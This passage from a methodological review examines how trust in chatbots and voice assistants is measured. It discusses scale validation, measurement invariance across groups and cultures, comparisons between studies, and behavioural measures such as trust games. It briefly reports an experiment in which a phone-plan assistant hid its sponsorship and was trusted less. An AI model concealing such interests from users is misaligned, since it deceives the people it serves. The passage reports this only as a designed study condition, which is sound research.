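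Leschanowsky and colleagues link the better reporting in privacy research to structural equation modelling. This method estimates how factors affect one another, for example whether privacy concerns reduce people's intention to use a voice assistant. Researchers must first specify which items belong to which factor, and the analysis then produces a loading for each item. They can use these loadings to calculate composite reliability and the average variance extracted. A researcher who averages five trust items to compare two chatbots doesn't need loadings, and so can easily report only Cronbach's alpha.

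Part of the gap between the two fields may therefore come from the questions they study. About a third of the privacy and security papers looked at why people adopt conversational AI, mostly with the Technology Acceptance Model or a similar one, and such studies often use structural equation models. Only about 15% of the trust papers used the Technology Acceptance Model.

The extra measures can reveal problems that alpha does not. Suppose five items each have a standardised loading of .7. Their alpha and composite reliability are both .83, comfortably above the usual minimum of .70. But their average variance extracted is .7², or .49, just below the usual minimum of .50. If a paper reported only alpha, readers would not know that more than half of the variation in the answers came from something other than the factor.

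Even full marks would not show that a scale measures trust. The scoring system bases the point for convergent validity on how well items reflect their own factor, so a paper can earn it without comparing its scale with any other measure of trust. It also gives no credit for criterion validity.

None of the papers in the review reported a value that missed its threshold, but this may be less reassuring than it sounds, because researchers who found a problem at first took steps to fix it. A common fix is to drop the weakest items, which changes the scale again. The improved figures then come from the same answers researchers used to choose which items to drop.

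Limited validation is also a problem beyond conversational AI. Larasati and colleagues write that most researchers who adapted trust questionnaires for AI ran only one validation test or none. For their own scale, which is about AI in medicine, Larasati and colleagues asked experts to review the items and then interviewed members of the public about how they understood the wording.

### What to report about an adapted scale

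Most of the information that readers need would fit in a one-page appendix like the one by Nordheim and colleagues, which pairs original items with new ones. A paper that uses an adapted trust scale should report:

- the definition of trust that the researchers used and the exact source of each item, including any version between the original and their own;
- the original and new wording of every item, with a list of the items they dropped and whether they dropped them before or after seeing the answers;
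- the name they gave the system, and whether people had used it, watched it or only read about it;
- the answer options, the order of the items and the method of scoring;
- the items in the language in which people answered them, and how the researchers checked the translation;
- the factor analysis and reliability from their own data, kept separate from figures they quote from earlier studies;
- at least one test against something outside the scale, such as whether scores fall when the chatbot gives wrong answers.

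## When trust findings can be compared across studies

Suppose one team reports that customers gave a bank's chatbot an average trust score of 4.7 out of 7, and another team reports 5.0 for the bank's human advisers. A reader might want to know whether customers trust the advisers more, whether a friendlier manner raises trust in both, or whether customers who trust their adviser are more likely to come back. Each question requires something different from the questionnaires, so the two studies may answer one but not the others.

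| What readers compare | What the questionnaires need | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average levels of trust | The same items, with equal loadings and intercepts | People rate some items lower for chatbots whatever their trust |
| Effects of a design feature | Items that work alike with and without the feature | The feature changes how people read an item |
| Links between trust and use | Items about the same kind of trust, with equal loadings | The studies differ in their samples or statistical models |

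### Equal trust, unequal averages

Say the bank's questionnaire has five items, three about competence and two about motives. One group of customers rates a human adviser and another rates the chatbot, and both groups have the same level of trust. But some customers think software has no motives, so they rate the chatbot low on those two items. In the measurement model, the intercepts of the motive items are 0.8 points lower for the chatbot.

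| | Each competence item | Each motive item | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adviser | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.00 |
| Chatbot | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.68 |

The averages differ by 0.32 points although trust is equal. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, this gap is larger than the effect of a Chinese label on human-like trust in the 2026 persuasion experiment (*d* = 0.26). With 100 customers in each group, the gap would be statistically significant, and a larger sample would only make the researchers more confident in the false conclusion that trust differs.

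Researchers could let the intercepts of the two items about motives differ and estimate trust mainly from the three items about competence. That comparison would be fine for a question about account fees, but less so if customers worry that the chatbot is selling them something.

### Effects of a design feature

An experiment that uses the same scale on two similar chatbots may avoid this error. Suppose the bank tests its chatbot against a version that explains its answers. The motive items are 0.8 points too low for both, so the shortfall cancels out when the scores are compared. If the explanations raise trust enough to add half a point to every item, the average goes from 4.68 to 5.18 and the researchers find the correct difference.

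The experiment with the phone-plan assistant that hid its sponsorship is fairly convincing despite the Jian scale's faults. Those faults applied to both assistants, and the dishonest one still scored much lower than the fair one.

This workaround fails if the feature changes how people read the items. Suppose the bank gives its chatbot a name, a face and a warm manner. Customers who found the motive items absurd may now find them less so, which could raise the average answer to those items from 4.2 to 4.6. The total score would then rise by 0.16 points even if nobody trusted the chatbot any more than before. Studies of humanlike design are therefore more likely to have this problem than studies of, say, accuracy.

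Comparing the size of an effect across studies is harder than comparing its direction. Researchers often divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which gives *d*. A half-point difference is a *d* of 0.50 if the standard deviation is 1.0, but 0.36 if it is 1.4. Computer science students may hold more similar views of chatbots than the general public does, so a study of them could report a larger *d* even if a chatbot feature raised trust by the same number of points in both groups.

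### Why surveys may disagree about trust and use

Links between trust and use are less sensitive to intercepts. If everyone rates the motive items 0.8 points too low, the customers with the most trust still have the highest scores, and the correlation with use stays the same.

Correlations depend on how much people in a sample differ. If trust and intended use correlate at .50 in one sample, they would correlate at about .28 in a second sample where the standard deviation of trust is half as large, even if each extra unit of trust went with the same increase in intention. Unstandardised coefficients avoid this problem, but only if the loadings are equal across samples.

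Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, pooled such links from studies of robots, automation, online shopping and other technology. Across seven studies, items that asked about trust directly had an average partial correlation of .55 with the intention to use a system, after removing what other measured factors explain. But about 95% of the variation among the seven results was due to something other than chance. The spread they report suggests that most similar studies would find a partial correlation between .2 and .9, so the average is a poor predictor of the next survey's result.

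The kind of trust also seems to matter. Beliefs about a system's capability had an average link of .28 with intention across three studies. Beliefs about its integrity had a link of only .12, but that figure comes from a single study and the true value might be zero.

Vimalkumar, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *'Okay Google, What About My Privacy?'*, surveyed more than 250 tech-savvy people about voice assistants in India. People who reported more trust expected the assistants to be more useful and were more inclined to use them. Those who saw a greater privacy risk had less trust, but the risk had no significant direct link with their intention to use the assistants. Pal, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of trust and its antecedents towards determining users' behavioral intention*, examined the link between trust and intention for voice-based consumer devices. Two surveys on this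 subject could easily reach opposite conclusions about whether trust predicts intention, and differences between their trust scales would be only one possible reason.

The survey items could certainly affect the findings. According to *The Investigation of Adoption of Voice-User Interface (VUI) in Smart Home Systems*, a study of older adults in China, technology adoption researchers mostly use "trust" to mean trust in a technology's ability. E-commerce researchers use it more for benevolence and integrity, which the study suggests may matter more for voice interfaces. Vimalkumar and colleagues included trust in both the technology and the service provider. Someone may be sure that Alexa will set a timer but much less sure what Amazon does with the recordings, so a survey about timers and a survey about recordings could find different relationships between trust and use.

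The samples could matter too. Tech-savvy people may vary less in their trust than the public does, which would weaken the correlation. They may also have more ways to protect their data, so their trust in the provider would affect their behavior less.

Different statistical models could produce the conflict even if both surveys used the same items and got identical answers. Vimalkumar and colleagues used a model in which trust can affect intention directly or by making people expect the assistant to be useful. In an invented example with standardised coefficients, trust has a link of .6 with expected usefulness, usefulness has a link of .5 with intention, and trust has a direct link of .1 with intention. The total link between trust and intention is .1 + .6 × .5, or .4. With 250 people, the total link would be clearly significant but the direct link would not. Researchers who left usefulness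 out would report that trust predicts intention, while those who included it and looked only at the direct link would report that trust does not.

Privacy creates a similar problem. Leschanowsky and colleagues note that some researchers treat trust as a cause of privacy perceptions, others as a result of them, and others as something that changes their effect. Each choice leads to a different estimate of how much trust contributes to people's intentions.

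Readers can separate some of these explanations by looking at the simple correlation between trust and intention in each survey, before the researchers add other variables to the model. If the simple correlations are alike, the scales are unlikely to have caused the conflict. If they differ, either the items or the samples could explain it, and researchers can tell which by giving both sets of items to the same people.

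### What the Human-AI Trust Scale permits

The second survey in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* tested whether the items of the Human-AI Trust Scale work alike in China (700 participants) and the United States (726 participants). The four factors and the loadings were the same in both countries, but the researchers had to let the intercepts of some items differ.

Equal loadings let researchers compare how trust relates to other variables in the two countries, such as whether an extra unit of competence trust goes with the same increase in use. They should use unstandardised coefficients for this, because trust also varied more in one country than in the other.

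Because only some of the intercepts are equal, ordinary averages can't be compared. A model that lets the unequal intercepts vary could still estimate the difference in trust, but the benevolence and integrity factor has only five items. If three of them had different intercepts, the comparison would depend on only the other two.

The paper's comparison of the countries may have this problem. More than half of the participants (54%) were in a group that trusted AI on every dimension and saw little risk in it. Americans had about half the odds that Chinese participants had of being in this group rather than the moderate one. But the researchers seem to have formed the groups from ordinary scores on the four factors. If Chinese participants gave some items higher ratings than equally trusting Americans did, too many Chinese participants would have ended up in the high-trust group. Repeating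 the analysis with scores that allow for the different intercepts would show how much of the gap remains.

(Readers should also be careful with the other groups. For three of them, the text describes Americans as less likely to be members but gives odds ratios between 3.78 and 6.88, which mean the reverse. The paper's discussion agrees with the ratios.)

These two samples would not represent their countries even if the scale were perfect. The participants came from different online panels, and the Americans were on average ten years older than the Chinese participants. About half of the Americans were women, compared with two-thirds of the Chinese.

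The comparison between men and women is better supported than the one between cultures, because the scale passed the invariance tests for gender. Men and women did not differ significantly in trust. The paper is right to conclude that the scale is invariant across gender, but it overstates the evidence when it concludes the same for culture.

### Questionnaire scores and behaviour

Researchers could avoid the problem of wording by comparing what people do. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a guide for researchers by Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, describes 30 measures and matches them to parts of the model of Mayer and colleagues. Questionnaires measure perceived trustworthiness, trust itself or a person's general tendency to trust. Accepting advice or handing over a task is risk-taking, which depends on trust but also on factors such as workload and the danger involved.

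Kohn and colleagues argue that when the Jian scale and people's reliance give different results, neither measure is necessarily bad, because they capture different parts of the process. This is reasonable, but it could also be used to dismiss any evidence against a bad scale. If trust scores don't predict reliance even when everyone has the same workload, stakes and alternatives, the scale has a problem.

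Behaviour isn't always easier to compare, either. Kohn and colleagues explain that researchers take a quick decision about a system's advice as a sign of trust, but a quick response to an alarm as a sign of distrust, since people who trust the automation pay less attention. A long response time could therefore indicate distrust in one study and trust in another.

Rates of following advice are also hard to compare, because studies can calculate them differently. Suppose a woman answers 20 questions about medicines, sees a chatbot's answers and then gives her final ones. Her first answers match the chatbot's on 15 questions, and she switches to its answer on three of the other five. Her final answers match the chatbot's 90% of the time, but she switched in only 60% of the cases where they disagreed. If one study reported the 90% and another the 60%, readers might think people trusted the second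 study's chatbot much less. The 60% is more informative about trust, because she could give the 15 matching answers without trusting the chatbot.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent experiment to use both questions and behaviour, reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They recruited 400 people in each of six countries: the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and chatted with GPT-4o in their own language for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as food.

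The researchers gave some participants a chatbot with a human name, emoji, an informal tone and uneven response times, and gave others one that looked and wrote more like a machine. They also made the chatbot either warm and curious about the user or factual and focused on the task. Afterwards, participants answered three questions on how much they trusted the AI, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other people.

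Participants also played a trust game. Each received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever a participant sent, and the AI decided how much to give back. Participants knew that the AI was trying to get as many points as possible for itself, so sending points was risky.

On a five-point scale of human-likeness, people rated the most humanlike chatbot 0.39 higher than the least humanlike one. But they sent the two chatbots almost exactly the same number of points (*d* = 0.002), and the researchers could rule out an average effect as large as *d* = 0.20. Self-reported trust didn't increase significantly in the full sample either.

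The questionnaire and the game therefore gave the same result for the average effect of humanlike design. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared groups, and two unrelated measures can both stay the same across groups, so this result doesn't show whether people with higher trust scores sent more points. Testing that would require correlating each person's score with the number of points they sent.

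The measures also cover different kinds of trust. The question about correct information concerns trust in the AI's competence, whereas the game concerns trust that the AI will be generous when it has a reason not to be. Someone could believe everything a chatbot says about rice and still send it nothing in the game. The game would be a good check on items about benevolence or fairness, but a poor one on items about accuracy.

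In some countries, the humanlike features seemed to affect people's answers. Brazilians reported more trust in a more humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version that had the humanlike appearance and style without the warmth. With about 100 participants per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.40 or more, and the researchers call these results exploratory. Both results compare people within the same country, so a translation that raised or lowered everyone's answers there wouldn't have caused them.

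Comparing the countries' average levels of trust would be riskier. The usual invariance test needs several items that measure the same thing, so researchers can't run it on a single question. The points in the game avoid translation problems, but willingness to gamble may differ between countries, and the cash value of a point varied by country.

Other recent evidence is weaker. In the 2025 study of scams on WhatsApp, participants reported more emotional trust in the language model than in the human partner and installed the app more often when dealing with the model, but the sample was tiny and participants thought both partners were human. Scores on the Human-AI Trust Scale correlate positively with how often people say they use generative AI, but frequent use is not the same as reliance, because people can use a chatbot all day and still check everything it tells them.

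A more direct test would have people fill in a trust scale and then answer questions they can't easily answer alone, with advice from a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. Researchers could then check whether trust scores predict who follows the advice, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Until such results exist for the main scales, a higher trust score is weak evidence that people will rely on a chatbot more.

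### Towards a common basis

Researchers have tried to make results easier to compare by agreeing on what the questionnaires measure. Razin and Feigh found 62 different trust questionnaires in 173 experiments published up to June 2021, and a third of the experiments used one the researchers had developed themselves. Razin and Feigh sorted the contents of the better-tested questionnaires into ten factors. Some of these are causes or results of trust, such as familiarity or the intention to use a system. The four below are closest to trust itself.

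| Razin and Feigh's name | Names in other questionnaires | Questionnaires that include it (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-based trust | Competence, functionality, performance | 19 |
| Affective trust | Benevolence, purpose, helpfulness | 15 |
| General trust | Trust, trust in automation | 14 |
| Structural trust | Integrity, honesty, fairness | 9 |

This is useful because the original names are confusing. "Reliance" can mean a belief in a system's integrity, a belief that it works reliably, or an intention to use it, depending on the questionnaire. The table also shows why total scores from two questionnaires may not be comparable. Most of the 25 questionnaires cover capability but only nine cover integrity, so a capable but dishonest chatbot would score higher on some than on others.

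But items grouped under the same name can measure different things. Affective trust in this scheme includes both benevolence and McKnight and colleagues' helpfulness factor, which is only about a program's help function. Razin and Feigh define affective trust as trust that the system will support the user's goals, but the affective trust factor in the Human-AI Trust Scale is largely about closeness.

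They also compared their factors with those in a 2011 review of scales for trust between people and found much the same ones. They think people use the trust they developed for one another when they deal with robots. That may be true, but some resemblance was inevitable because many of the machine scales took their factors from Mayer and colleagues. The resemblance is evidence that researchers ask similar questions about people and machines, but it doesn't show that respondents answer them in the same way.

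Kohn and colleagues also suspect that scales written for people or robots may not suit every kind of automation, and they call for research on which scales suit which. They advise researchers to decide which part of the trust process they want to measure and to use more than one measure of it. For comparing studies, they suggest a simpler scheme with three components: judgements of trustworthiness, attitudes of trust, and trusting behaviour. If researchers always reported which of the three they had measured, readers could at least avoid treating a competence rating and a decision to follow advice as the same result.

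Better labels can show which studies are worth comparing, but researchers need new data to put those studies' numbers on the same scale. They could collect it in several ways.

The easiest way to make studies comparable is to share some items. Teams could keep their own questionnaires but all include the same four or five items, with the same answer options and in the same position. Readers could then compare the studies on those items alone, or use them to link the longer scales. One shared item wouldn't be enough, because nobody could tell whether a difference came from trust or from that item. With several, readers can spot an item whose results in one study don't fit with the others.

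Giving two scales to the same people shows whether the scales measure nearly the same thing and how to convert one score into the other. Suppose people average 4.5 on scale A, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and 3.8 on scale B, with a standard deviation of 0.9. A score of 5.7 on A is one standard deviation above average, so it corresponds to 4.7 on B. The conversion is useful only if the scales correlate very strongly. If they correlate at .6, one score accounts for 36% of the variation in the other, and many people who score 5.7 on A will score far from 4.7 on B. The flight-simulator studies, in which the Jian scale was only weakly related to a version of Madsen and Gregor's, suggest that some popular scales have no useful conversion. Researchers should also vary which scale comes first, since people may try to keep their answers consistent.

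Unlike either of these methods, invariance tests provide evidence that the same items work alike for different groups, chatbots or kinds of adviser. They would detect the two motive items in the bank's questionnaire, because those items don't follow the same pattern as the other three.

However, these tests wouldn't catch a shift that affected every item. Suppose customers are reluctant to give software high marks for anything and rate all five items 0.8 points lower for the chatbot than they would for an equally trusted adviser. If the items have equal loadings, the ratings will still fit the model, so the test won't detect the shift and the model will count the whole 0.8 points as a difference in trust.

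Only evidence from outside the questionnaire could reveal that mistake. The bank could offer customers the same recommendation, at the same risk, from either the adviser or the chatbot, and record who accepts it. If customers who gave the chatbot 4.2 accepted its recommendation as often as customers who gave the adviser 5.0 accepted his, the gap in scores would probably reflect how people rate software more than how much they trust it.
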